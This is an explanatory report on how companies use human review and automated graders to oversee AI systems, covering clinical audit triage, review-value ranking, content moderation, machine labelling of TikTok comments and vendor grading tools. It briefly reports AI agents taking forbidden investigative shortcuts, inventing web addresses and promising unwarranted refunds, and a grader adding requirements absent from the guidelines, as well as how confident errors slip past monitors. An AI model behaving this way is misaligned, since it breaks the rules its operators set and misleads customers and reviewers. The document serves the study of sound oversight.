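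The number of human labels thus depends heavily on how often the company releases a new version. With the good grader in the table, measuring one version to within a point takes about 690 labels, or 69 hours. A desk that updates its AI agent once a month needs only one half-time reviewer for this. If it released a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, and measured each one as precisely, it would need more than 300 hours of review a day, even if it received no more tickets.

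## Choosing which outputs people check in a clinical audit

A company that knows its AI system's error rate still doesn't know which answers are wrong. People have to find the wrong answers to correct them before they do harm, and checking a random sample finds few of them. Triage with a score can find more. Software estimates how likely each output is to be wrong, releases the ones that look safe and sends the others to a person. Researchers call this last step deferral.

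The score used to choose outputs for review may be the AI system's own stated confidence, an automated grader's rating or the prediction of a separate model trained on past mistakes. The company then picks a threshold. If a support desk sets it at 90 percent confidence, every answer below that waits for a reviewer. A higher threshold catches more errors but takes more review time.

For triage, the score needs to rank wrong outputs below right ones, but it doesn't have to be a true probability. A system that reports 95 percent confidence and is right 80 percent of the time can still be useful if it tends to report less confidence when it is wrong. Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, measured how well the scores from 16 AI systems ranked outputs on the same clinical task.

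### Auditing patient records

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose READY, a procedure for working out how much human review an AI system needs before it is reliable enough for a particular job. Their test concerns correcting verdicts, since people would review the doubtful ones before anyone used them.

The task comes from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 750 cases built from de-identified records of real hospital patients. Clinicians wrote 25 types of question. One is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The AI system must work out the patient's usual level of creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail), find the time of the scan and the later blood tests, check for long-term dialysis and apply the clinical definition. It then answers yes,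 no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous", cites its evidence and states its confidence as a percentage.

Several AI models produced the reference verdicts by following the clinicians' specifications, and a board of clinicians reviewed a subset to calibrate them. A verdict counts as "wrong" if it differs from this reference, which may contain errors.

### Finding the cheapest review policy

The policy under test is simple. If the system's stated confidence reaches the threshold, the hospital accepts the verdict, and otherwise a clinician reviews it. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

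reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those verdicts, and h is the accuracy of the verdicts that people review. Raising the threshold lowers c and usually raises a.

Chatrath and colleagues randomly split the cases into two halves of 375. On the first half, they looked for the threshold that required the least review while beating the reliability target by five percentage points. They then applied that threshold unchanged to the second half. A system qualified only if the lower 95 percent confidence bound on its reliability in the second half also reached the target.

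Testing on the second half is necessary because a threshold chosen using 375 cases will partly fit the quirks of those cases. Across all the systems and targets, 95 percent of the chosen policies qualified with the five-point margin, but only 46 percent without it. GLM-5.2 failed at a target of 76 percent even with the margin. Its policy sent only 10.9 percent of cases to people and scored 76.2 percent on the second half, but the lower bound was 72.5 percent, below the target.

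### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

On the first half, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases without any review, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. To qualify at the 76 percent target, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 percent of cases, and Sonnet 5 29.6 percent. A hospital using GPT-5.4 would therefore have to pay for about a third more review than one using Sonnet 5.

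The difference arises because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. In the half of cases where each system was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 was right 79.2 percent of the time. AUROC measures this ability as the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Sonnet 5 scored 0.681 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.601, so neither system's confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones very well.

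Accuracy and AUROC were almost unrelated across the 16 systems. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the highest AUROC, 0.711, but was among the least accurate, at 66.4 percent. A company that chooses its AI system by accuracy alone may therefore have more review work than it expected.

The comparison of Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 probably makes the effect look tidier than it is. Chatrath and colleagues picked this pair from 120 possible ones after seeing the results for the first half. Their breakdown by verdict implies that the two systems were less evenly matched on the second half, where Sonnet 5 was right about 75 percent of the time without review and GPT-5.4 about 69 percent. This difference did not cause the gap in review, because the thresholds came from the first half, but it suggests how much results can vary between samples of 375.

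Some systems also state only a few confidence levels, which leaves few possible thresholds. MiniMax-M3 and Qwen-3.7-Plus were equally accurate on the first half, and Qwen had the better AUROC, but people had to review 61.9 percent of Qwen's outputs and only 33.9 percent of MiniMax's. Qwen's nearest usable threshold gave 87.4 percent reliability, far above the target.

A cruder rule worked about as well as a confidence threshold alone. It sent every "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous" verdict to a person and applied the threshold only to yes and no verdicts. People had to review 48.9 percent of verdicts on average, compared with 53.0 percent using the threshold alone. Chatrath and colleagues had expected the rule to waste review time, but on the second half, the systems were right in only 49 percent of these indeterminate verdicts, compared with 76 percent of the others. A support desk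 could likewise find that the type of request predicts errors as well as the AI agent's confidence does.

### How accurate the reviewers have to be

No clinician reviewed the cases these policies would have sent to people. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewed verdicts would be right 90 percent of the time, then repeated the calculations with other values. The table gives the share of cases people would have to review for each system to reach the 76 percent target.

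| Assumed accuracy of reviewed verdicts | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

The difference between the two systems nearly disappears when reviewers are perfect. It grows as reviewers get worse, because each review helps less and the system has to select more carefully which verdicts to keep. A hospital that overestimates its reviewers will underestimate how much review it needs and give too little attention to how well its AI system ranks its own errors.

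A single success rate for reviewers is also too simple, because the cases a system is unsure about are likely to be harder for people as well, and tired or hurried reviewers would do worse. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers' success could vary with the threshold and recommend measuring it directly.

The share of cases people must review rises steeply with the target. For Claude Opus 5, one of the most accurate systems, people had to review 0.8 percent of cases to meet a target of 71 percent, 22.4 percent for 76 percent and 37.9 percent for 80 percent. For GPT-5.4, they had to review 59.2 percent to meet the 80 percent target. For a target of 85 percent, they had to review more than 90 percent of cases for every system.

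Much of that last jump comes from the method. With the five-point margin, a policy with an 85 percent target had to reach 90 percent on the first half, the most reviewers could achieve even if they handled every case. The verdicts that weren't sent to reviewers were less accurate than that at every threshold, so nearly every case had to go to people. Better reviewers would reduce the number of cases that need review, but a company whose reviewers are right 90 percent of the time cannot promise 95 percent reliability through this kind of review, however many people it hires.

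A stricter definition of success also increases the number of cases people must review. In 21.9 percent of the 12,000 runs, the system broke a rule about how to investigate, for example by taking a forbidden shortcut, and some of those runs still reached the right verdict. When Chatrath and colleagues counted runs that broke a rule as failures, the average share of cases needing review across all targets rose from 53.0 to 69.8 percent. The number of Gemini models that could meet the 76 percent target only if people reviewed every case rose from one to all three.

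### When the riskiest output is not the best one to check

READY sends people the outputs most likely to be wrong. Errors usually differ in how much harm they do and how much effort they take to fix, so these may not be the outputs most worth checking. Suppose a support desk's AI agent writes two doubtful answers. One interprets a disputed contract and is 90 percent likely to be wrong, but a reviewer would need 20 minutes and could settle the question only one time in ten. The other quotes a fee and is 50 percent likely to be wrong, and a reviewer can correct it from the price list in four minutes.

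Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking outputs by a score that takes these differences into account:

review value = probability wrong × fixability × impact ÷ review cost

Fixability runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the evidence needed for a correction is available and whether it supports one clear fix. If a mistake about the contract would do twice as much harm as one about the fee, the contract answer scores 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 ÷ 20 = 0.009. The fee answer scores 0.5 × 1 × 1 ÷ 4 = 0.125, about 14 times as much, so the reviewer should check the fee answer first.

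Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers based on facts from company financial reports and scientific papers. Half of the answers were deliberately wrong. They altered a number, reversed a direction (such as describing a rise as a fall), overstated how widely a finding applied, drew the wrong conclusion or added an unsupported claim. The researchers compared ranking by risk alone with ranking by review value, using the same risk estimates for both.

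With capacity to review 144 answers, or 20 percent of the total, both methods left about 60 percent of the 360 wrong answers unreviewed. Even a perfect ranking would have missed 216 of them, which is also 60 percent. Nearly every answer that either method selected was wrong.

The methods differed in how many of the selected errors reviewers could fix. The share of wrong answers left uncorrected fell from 0.881 with the risk ranking to 0.716 with the review-value ranking, so the same number of reviews (144) led to about 102 corrections instead of 43.

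The researchers simulated these corrections with fixed rules instead of using human reviewers. The rules assumed that reviewers could always repair altered numbers and reversed directions but never overstated findings or wrong conclusions. The researchers also gave the first two types high fixability scores and the last two low ones, so the ranking was bound to do well if it could distinguish the error types. When they raised the components of those scores by 0.2, the ranking's advantage disappeared. The main test assigned every answer the same review cost, so it provides little evidence about that part of the formula.

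Review-value ranking also left more serious errors unreviewed. When Park and colleagues weighted each wrong answer by its assumed impact, the share left unreviewed rose from 0.549 to 0.668. The ranking favored altered numbers, which were easy to fix, over wrong conclusions, which were three times as harmful on the researchers' scale. In a smaller test on 200 answers, where a language model estimated the risk, the full score slightly reduced both measures, so this trade-off does not always arise.

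A company can avoid part of the problem by broadening its definition of fixability to include withholding a bad answer, which Park and colleagues give no credit for. A reviewer who can't settle a contract dispute in 20 minutes can still stop the AI agent from sending a confident and possibly costly reply. If the reviewer can recognize the problem and pass the ticket to a specialist, the answer may belong near the top of the review queue.

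The benefit was smaller when errors were rarer. With only 5 percent of answers wrong and the same 20 percent review budget, a desk could review four times as many answers as there were errors, so the order mattered less. Both rankings missed about 16 percent of the errors. The share left uncorrected fell from 0.632 to 0.551, about half the improvement in the main test.

### Review queues at Wayfair and Meta

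Tests on data from working systems give a better idea of what triage can achieve. Wayfair, an online furniture retailer, must decide whether a product photo can serve as the main image in a listing. A photo must meet 11 requirements, such as containing no added text and keeping the product as the main focus. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that sends each photo to a cheap language model, the same model with extra reasoning time, or a person.

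The router was trained on 6,550 photos that people had already judged and tested on 1,405 others from the company's production work. It sent 21.7 percent of the test photos to people, and overall accuracy was 82.8 percent, compared with 68.0 percent for the cheap model alone. The 82.8 percent figure counts every human decision as correct. If people were right 90 percent of the time, as READY assumes, it would be about 80.7 percent.

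If Wayfair had sent the same number of photos to people at random and left the others to the cheap model, accuracy would have been about 75 percent. Slightly less than half of the improvement therefore came from having people check photos at all, and most of the rest came from choosing which photos they checked. Among the photos the router handled without a person, about 22 percent of the decisions were still wrong.

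A simple confidence threshold did nearly as well, reaching 82.0 percent accuracy with people reviewing 20.0 percent of the photos. The router's clearer advantage was that it needed less computation, because it used the reasoning version less. It also predicted when both versions would fail, which they did on 51 percent of the photos it sent to people. Extra reasoning didn't help with the photos sent to people, as the reasoning version got 34 percent of them right and the direct version got 40 percent.

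Wayfair's reviews can also help with teaching. Both versions of the model often failed on the same subjective rules, such as whether the product was the main focus, but never failed together on the six objective ones. People may also disagree about the subjective rules, so those are the ones to clarify first.

Meta has far more material to rank. According to its published criteria, it ranks posts for human review by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. The first two factors correspond to impact in the review-value formula. Fixability is not among the criteria, probably because it varies less on a social network, where reviewers can take down almost any post that breaks the rules. Meta does not publish the weights it gives the factors.

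Reviewers used to spend most of their time on posts that users had reported, many of which were harmless or only mildly offensive. Meta says that the new review order directs them to worse content and gives its models more useful decisions to learn from. Its description includes no figures showing how much the change helped.

A ranked queue must also suit the people available to work through it. Park and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Alves and colleagues on a deferral method that assigns all the cases together, accounting for the costs of different errors and each expert's workload limit. For example, suppose two analysts at a bank can each check 60 fraud alerts a day, and 60 real card frauds and 60 real account takeovers come in. The first analyst recognizes 95 percent of card frauds and 90 percent of takeovers, while the second recognizes 90 percent of card frauds and 60 percent of takeovers.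 Giving the takeovers to the first analyst and the card frauds to the second would catch 108 cases on average, compared with 93 if the assignments were swapped.

The first analyst is better at catching both takeovers and card frauds but cannot check all 120 alerts. The two analysts catch 108 frauds if the first checks the takeovers and the second checks the card frauds, but 93 if they swap. A support desk could likewise reserve its senior staff for contract questions and have newer colleagues check fees and delivery dates.

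### A day of triage at the support desk

Suppose 250 of a support desk's 5,000 daily answers are wrong and reviewers can check 500 answers a day, which takes 50 hours at six minutes each. If the desk picks the 500 at random, they will include about 25 of the wrong answers. If it instead picks the 500 with the highest risk scores, and those contain 60 percent of the errors, they will include 150. The other 100 wrong answers will still reach customers, so the error rate falls from 5 to 2 percent, provided reviewers recognize and fix every error they see.

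That score would have to be much better than the confidence the AI systems stated in the clinical audit. The table shows estimates of how many errors the desk would find with scores of different quality, assuming the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

| Triage score | AUROC | Wrong answers found | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.50 | 25 | 225 |
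| As good as GPT-5.4's confidence | 0.60 | 43 | 207 |
| As good as Sonnet 5's confidence | 0.68 | 63 | 187 |
| As good as the best of the 16 systems | 0.71 | 72 | 178 |
| 60 percent of errors in the riskiest tenth | 0.89 | 150 | 100 |

Support tickets may be easier to rank than clinical records, but a support desk should still test its ranking score on a random sample of human-checked answers before relying on that score. It shouldn't assume that checking the answers with low stated confidence will catch most of the errors.

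Triage also becomes less effective if volume grows and review capacity does not. Suppose tickets double to 10,000, with 500 wrong answers, and the desk can still check only 500 tickets. If the riskiest twentieth contains 40 percent of the errors, reviewers find 200, more than before, but the number of wrong answers reaching customers triples from 100 to 300. To keep the error rate at 2 percent with the same score, the desk would have to double its review hours.

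### Confident errors and random audits

Triage by confidence score misses wrong answers that have high scores. In the clinical audit, the Gemini models gave 100 percent confidence on up to 73 percent of cases. A threshold cannot separate cases with the same score, so a hospital has to accept all of them or review all of them. On the second half of the cases, Gemini-3.1-Pro gave its highest confidence to about two thirds of its verdicts. The reported results imply that roughly 19 percent of those verdicts were wrong, and that these mistakes made up about half of all its errors.

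The systems' accuracy fell much more than their confidence on difficult cases. When they answered "medically ambiguous", they were right 34 percent of the time but stated an average confidence of 80 percent.

A second model can catch some of the errors that the first was confident about. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), one language model labeled images and short texts for training other models, and several models estimated the chance that each label was wrong. People then checked the labels rated most likely to be wrong. The best model for finding errors was usually a different one from the labeler, though the labeler was competitive on most datasets. The experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, and the labels were training data, where a few remaining errors do less harm than a wrong answer to a customer.

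Two models can also make the same mistake. At Wayfair, the direct version was wrong on 32 percent of photos and the reasoning version on 31 percent. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 10 percent of photos, but both were wrong on 21 percent. Some overlap was likely because these were two settings of one model, but different models can also share errors if they rely on the same outdated document.

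Meta's moderation has a similar weakness. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that software may remove a post without human review when it rates a violation as nearly certain, and that people review less certain cases. If that rating is wrong, no reviewer sees the post unless its author appeals.

Such mistakes may become more important as Meta relies less on human reviewers. Language models took over about half of the company's human moderation requests in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees have since said the AI systems remove harmless posts and struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replies that in its tests the systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes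 than people on average. Both accounts could be true, because the systems could make fewer mistakes on average but still make many in a few languages.

Errors in the other direction can go unnoticed for a long time. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that a new system stopped 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught before to steal people's login details. Meta had already noted in *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) that people sometimes see harmful content mainly because nobody has detected or reported it, so it measures how often users see such content whether or not anyone has flagged it.

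A support desk can look for confident errors by spending part of its review time on a random audit of the answers that triage would release. Moving 50 of the 500 daily reviews to the audit only slightly reduces the number of errors found. If the riskiest twentieth of the 5,000 tickets contains 40 percent of the errors and the next twentieth contains another 20 percent, the desk misses about ten errors a day at the bottom of the triage queue and finds about one in the audit, for a total of 141 instead of 150.

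In return, the desk learns how many errors triage misses. After 20 working days, reviewers will have audited 1,000 of the released answers and found around 24 errors. That is an error rate of 2.4 percent, give or take one point, or roughly 70 to 150 missed errors a day. The desk cannot get this figure from reviews of flagged tickets alone. To estimate the error rate for all tickets, it has to weight the flagged and released groups by their size, as Pinterest does with its samples.

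The audit also gives the desk examples for improving the score, because a risk model retrained only on tickets it flagged can't learn from the errors it missed. Suppose the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 but forgets to update one help page, and the AI agent gives the old period to 60 customers a day. The agent's confidence score is high, an automated grader that uses the same page passes the answers, and the customers are pleased. A daily audit of 50 answers has a 48 percent chance of including at least one of these wrong answers on the first day and a 96 percent chance within five days. The outdated page supports the answer, so the reviewer will notice the mistake only if they know the new policy.

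## Machine labels in place of human ones in a TikTok experiment

A support desk that audits 50 answers a day collects about 1,000 labelled examples a month, which is plenty for measuring an error rate but may be too few for training a model to recognize many kinds of mistake. An automated grader can label 25,000 short texts for about $30. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) tests whether a model learns as much from machine labels as from human ones, using German comments from TikTok.

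The task was to detect hostility toward immigrants in comments on the official accounts of six German political parties. Hostile comments are hard to distinguish from those that only criticize immigration policy, because the two often use similar words. From about 278,000 comments, a Llama model picked out the 25,974 that discussed immigration.

Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of the 25,974 comments. In an earlier trial, ten other people had judged only whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and their agreement was poor (a kappa of 0.175), so the researchers split the question in two. The crowdworkers first judged whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and, if it does, whether it portrays these groups negatively, for example through stereotypes or talk of deportation. A comment counts as hostile only if both answers are yes. Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the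 open-weight Qwen3.5, answered the same two questions about all the comments.

People supplied all the labels used for testing. Three or six crowdworkers judged each of 1,200 comments, and the majority decided the label. The researchers used 15 percent of these comments to decide when to stop training and the rest for the final test. An expert relabelled 120 of the 1,200 without seeing the crowdworkers' answers and agreed with the majority 88 percent of the time. The remaining 3,800 comments, each judged by one crowdworker, were for training.

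### Choosing which labels to buy

Active learning tries to get more out of a small labelling budget by buying labels for the cases expected to teach the model most. In this experiment it had five steps:

1. Take human labels for 30 comments, five from each party's account.
2. Train a classifier, a small model that sorts comments into hostile and other, on those labels.
3. Have the classifier estimate the probability p that each unlabelled comment is hostile.
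4. Pick the 50 comments that look most informative and get human labels for them.
5. Retrain the classifier from scratch on all the labels so far, then return to step 3.

After ten rounds, the classifier has 530 labels. The simplest way to pick the 50 comments is by entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when the classifier assigns equal probabilities to a comment being hostile or not, and 0.29 when it assigns 95 percent to one of the two. Hakimi and colleagues also tried three other selection methods, some of which select for variety among the comments. They simulated the process, since crowdworkers had already labelled all 3,800 comments and the software revealed each label when the method selected that comment.

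They trained four classifiers, three built for German and one multilingual, and scored them with F1. Suppose 100 of 500 comments are hostile, and a classifier flags 120 comments, 70 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 58 percent. Its recall, the share of hostile comments it finds, is 70 percent. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

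This gives 0.64 for hostile comments and 0.90 for the other 400. The average is 0.77, about the score of the best classifier in the experiment. The table shows this average, with entropy as the active learning method.

| Training labels | Reported cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 human, random | $44 | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| 530 human, actively chosen | $44 | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.706 | 0.704 |
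| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| About 25,000 from GPT-5.2 | $29 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| About 25,000 from Qwen3.5 | own hardware | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

The 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2 beat the 530 actively chosen human labels by 0.048 to 0.068 on three of the four classifiers and roughly tied with them on german-bert. They also beat the full set of 3,800 human labels on the same three classifiers, but did worse by 0.022 on german-bert. When human and Qwen3.5 labels covered the same 3,800 comments, the human labels did better on all four classifiers.

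With human labels, active learning by entropy ended 0.002 to 0.026 ahead of random selection, but with GPT-5.2's labels the gain disappeared on two of the classifiers. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that none of the four methods reliably beat random selection. They think this is partly because the Llama model had already removed the irrelevant comments, leaving less for active learning to do. A support desk's tickets are more mixed, so a method that picks out unfamiliar ones could save a lot of reading when some kinds of request are rare.

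Selecting cases helped more in *CrowdAgent* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), though the study cleaned up a dataset's labels and did not test a new model trained on them. In one task, sorting posts about disasters, language models and small classifiers first labelled every post, with 79.3 percent accuracy. People then labelled 5 percent of the posts, chosen because the machine labels were uncertain and the posts differed from each other, and accuracy rose to 82.2 percent. Correcting a random 5 percent would have added about one point. After three such rounds, people had labelled 15 percent of the posts, and their work cost about $8 of the $12 total.

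### Why the machine labels worked

On the same 3,800 comments, GPT-5.2's labels were not obviously better than the crowdworkers', giving scores between 0.004 lower and 0.034 higher. The crowdworkers agreed with only 61 percent of GPT-5.2's hostile labels. But the human training labels were noisy because each came from one person, and the share of comments marked as hostile ranged from 17.5 percent for the most lenient crowdworker to 37 percent for the strictest. GPT-5.2 applied one standard throughout, and it could label six times as many comments for a tenth of the reported price.

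That price comparison somewhat overstates the cost of human training labels. Hakimi and colleagues spread the cost of the human study evenly over 5,000 comments, although the test comments took three to six judgments each. If the cost were divided by the number of judgments instead, the 530 training labels would have cost about $23 and the 3,800 about $165. The 3,800 human labels would still cost nearly six times as much as 25,000 machine labels, but the 530 would cost slightly less than the machine labels.

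The crowdworkers' pay was also based on only about ten seconds per judgment. At a support desk where a ticket takes six minutes to check, 3,800 human labels would take 380 hours. A machine grader would also have to read longer texts, but the saving would probably be larger than on TikTok.

The F1 scores don't reflect some problems with the machine labels. Classifiers trained on human labels made 2 to 14 percent of their errors with more than 90 percent confidence. The range was 11 to 30 percent for classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21 to 39 percent for those trained on Qwen3.5's. A company that sends only low-confidence cases to people would therefore catch fewer of the errors if it used machine labels. GPT-5.2 also marked comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did. The topic was too small to affect the overall score much, but the difference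 would matter to a political party whose supporters write about borders.

The test set contains only comments that the Llama model kept, so it cannot show whether the model discarded any hostile ones. GPT-5.2 checked 500 discarded comments and found none about immigration, but no person checked them. All the comments came from the same period, so the experiment does not show how long the machine labels would stay useful.

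### Software that scores every support conversation

Companies that sell support software now use automated graders for measurement and triage on a much larger scale. Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT* gives the commercial argument. Fin's business customers that use post-conversation surveys send them for 39 percent of conversations and get replies from 21 percent of recipients, so only 8 percent of conversations are rated. Fin's CX Score instead uses a language model to rate conversations from 1 to 5, based on whether the problem was solved, how the customer seemed to feel and the quality of the service.

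Fin says its experienced support staff scored 2,000 conversations by hand and that its CX Score matched their ratings with an F-score of 0.8. *CX Scores*, published when the company was still called Intercom, describes a validation set of thousands of conversations, each scored by two reviewers where possible, and says F1 had to exceed 0.8. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but they at least describe a comparison with human ratings.

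A grader with an F1 of 0.8 still makes many mistakes. If 500 of a desk's 5,000 daily conversations are bad, and the grader misses as many as it wrongly flags, it will find 400, miss 100 and raise 100 false alarms. Fin also does not say whether its 0.8 is for recognizing bad conversations or good ones, which matters because if 80 percent of conversations were good, a grader that approved all of them would score 0.89 at recognizing good ones.

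The CX Score rated conversations handled by support workers lower than customers did, and those handled by Fin's AI agent higher. Fin attributes the higher ratings to customers' prejudice against bots and cites outside research that found such a prejudice. The grader could also be missing the AI agent's mistakes. Fin could settle this by publishing how well the score matched its own reviewers' ratings on only the AI agent's conversations.

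Fin's *Understand customer experience at scale with the CX Score* also lists exceptions to scoring "every conversation": phone calls, open conversations and those with too little information. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing IT and customer service, takes a cheaper approach. Its automatic evaluation samples about 10 percent of each day's conversations, according to *Evaluation in the Virtual Agent's asset record*.

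Customer satisfaction also doesn't show whether an answer followed the rules, so Fin offers separate scorecards on which a company writes its own criteria. The software can mark a conversation as passed if it meets every criterion scored by AI, leaving staff to review the failures. But *Monitors explained*, Tyrangiel's help page for Fin's product, lists scoring against a company's own support articles and policies as a future feature. If a customer reopens a conversation, the original evaluation stands, according to Intercom's *What is the difference between a Monitor and a Scorecard?* An AI agent could promise a refund it shouldn't have, pass the evaluation, and keep that pass when the customer returns to complain.

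Zachary Stauber, who runs the team responsible for the AI agent on Salesforce's help site, writes that staff at first read every transcript. Within about a month, the agent was handling thousands of conversations a week, and staff could not keep up. Support engineers and product experts now write realistic test questions and say what a relevant, correct and complete answer to each must contain. Twice a month, software puts the questions to the agent, and Salesforce's own AI grades the answers. The pass rate rose from 60 to 76 percent.

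Staff then read the failures and classify the causes. In one test, they found that the AI agent was inventing web addresses. Fixing this raised the pass rate from 59 to 67 percent, according to Salesforce's *How Do You Know if Your AI Agent Is Doing a Good Job?* The team has several hundred test questions and wants about 1,000. At a 76 percent pass rate, 1,000 questions would produce 240 failures. Reading them at six minutes each would take 24 hours, regardless of how many customers use the site.

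Stauber describes no similar check of the answers that pass. He also plans to grade real conversations on tone, empathy and flow, but notes that these general standards do not cover correctness. To grade correctness, his team is grouping similar questions so that experts can write criteria for each group.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

Using one language model to grade another works badly when both make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models made more similar errors. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, it overrated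 models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

Salesforce's arrangement could have this problem, but the experts' written criteria should reduce it, because the grader can compare an answer with them instead of relying on what it learned in training.

Adding graders from other companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The number of independent graders that would give the same amount of information is:

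effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of graders and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three graders with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Six leading models and five smaller ones were together equivalent to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. But a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three strongest. A unanimous verdict is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, but adding weaker models to make the votes more independent can make the decision worse.

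### Company rules and changing standards

Graders can also miss violations of rules they have been given. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao et al., 2026) tested graders on 318 conversations from simulated contact centers for airlines, healthcare and insurance. The AI agent had broken some of the centers' guidelines in these conversations, and the graders were given those guidelines. The best general model, Gemini 3 Pro, detected 91 to 95 percent of the violations, while GPT-5 detected 78 to 84 percent. Gemini judged every turn correctly, including which rule applied, in only 49 to 57 percent of conversations. Some of the researchers work or worked at Cresta, which sells contact-center software.

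That last measure is severe because the conversations averaged about 17 turns, so a grader that was right on 97 percent of turns would get only about 60 percent of whole conversations right. The researchers also chose violations that an automated grader had missed, and newer models may do better. The pattern of GPT-5's errors is more informative than the totals. It was too strict with acceptable replies, adding requirements that were not in the guidelines, and too lenient with bad ones. In 70 percent of the missed violations the researchers examined, it had matched the reply to the wrong rule.

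Yang and colleagues also trained a grader with 8 billion parameters on 1,400 generated examples from the airline domain. It detected 87 to 89 percent of violations across the three industries, up from 26 to 32 percent before this training. No one had to label the examples because the researchers had planted the violations themselves. A company could train a grader on its own rules in a similar way if someone has written them down.

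A written rule may not be enough if it has too little effect on the grader's verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of grading criteria for health conversations, which should have flipped every verdict. Only 17 percent flipped with Gemma and 32 percent with Llama. Another language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain most of the failures. Narrower instructions seem to help. In *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), a grader given only a company's full policy agreed with people much less than one given the specific requirements for each question.

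People also discover and revise their criteria as they read a model's outputs, according to *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026). Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Both organizations that described their labelling in detail had this problem. The TikTok researchers rewrote their question after seeing how people answered it, and Salesforce found "false failures", where the AI agent had answered correctly and the fault was in the criteria, the testing tool or the reviewers' judgment.

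In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart, and included the same human-written idea in both. Each person's two scores for that idea agreed only moderately (a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect). The team tuned the AI system to the first round's ratings, and the new ideas it chose scored higher in the second round. The gain disappeared after the team adjusted for the change in how people rated the repeated idea.

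The average score for the repeated idea rose by only 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that individual ratings are unreliable than that everyone's standards moved in the same direction. People should also be more consistent when deciding whether a refund is within 30 days than when judging the promise of a research idea. The practical risk for a company is training a grader on one batch of judgments and assuming its agreement with that batch is permanent.

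### The human work that remains

A small set of human labels can expose all of these faults if the company keeps it up to date. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of grader and model against known answers, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to find the errors that graders share. Reviewers should label the cases without seeing the grader's verdict, so it doesn't influence them. The company can also use these labels in the statistical corrections that make a grader's overall score trustworthy.

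A hundred labels are enough to reveal a common fault but can easily miss a rare one. Old labels can also hide a fault, because if nobody relabels the test cases after a policy change, a grader that still applies the old rule will look perfect. Repeating a few old cases in each batch, as Zhang and colleagues did, would help show whether a change in scores came from the AI system or from the reviewers.

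In the TikTok experiment, the crowdworkers made 3,800 judgments for training and 4,350 for the test set. If GPT-5.2 had labeled the training data instead, they would have made 47 percent fewer judgments. The researchers would still have needed the test set, but they could have trained on ten times as many comments without enlarging it.

People also have to judge new kinds of cases before a grader can learn from them. If a company recalls a product for the first time, someone has to decide who gets a refund, who gets a replacement, and what the support desk should tell customers who have already thrown the product away. A grader can then apply those decisions to thousands of later conversations. If it guessed on the first day instead, however confidently, it would only repeat its own assumptions in those conversations.

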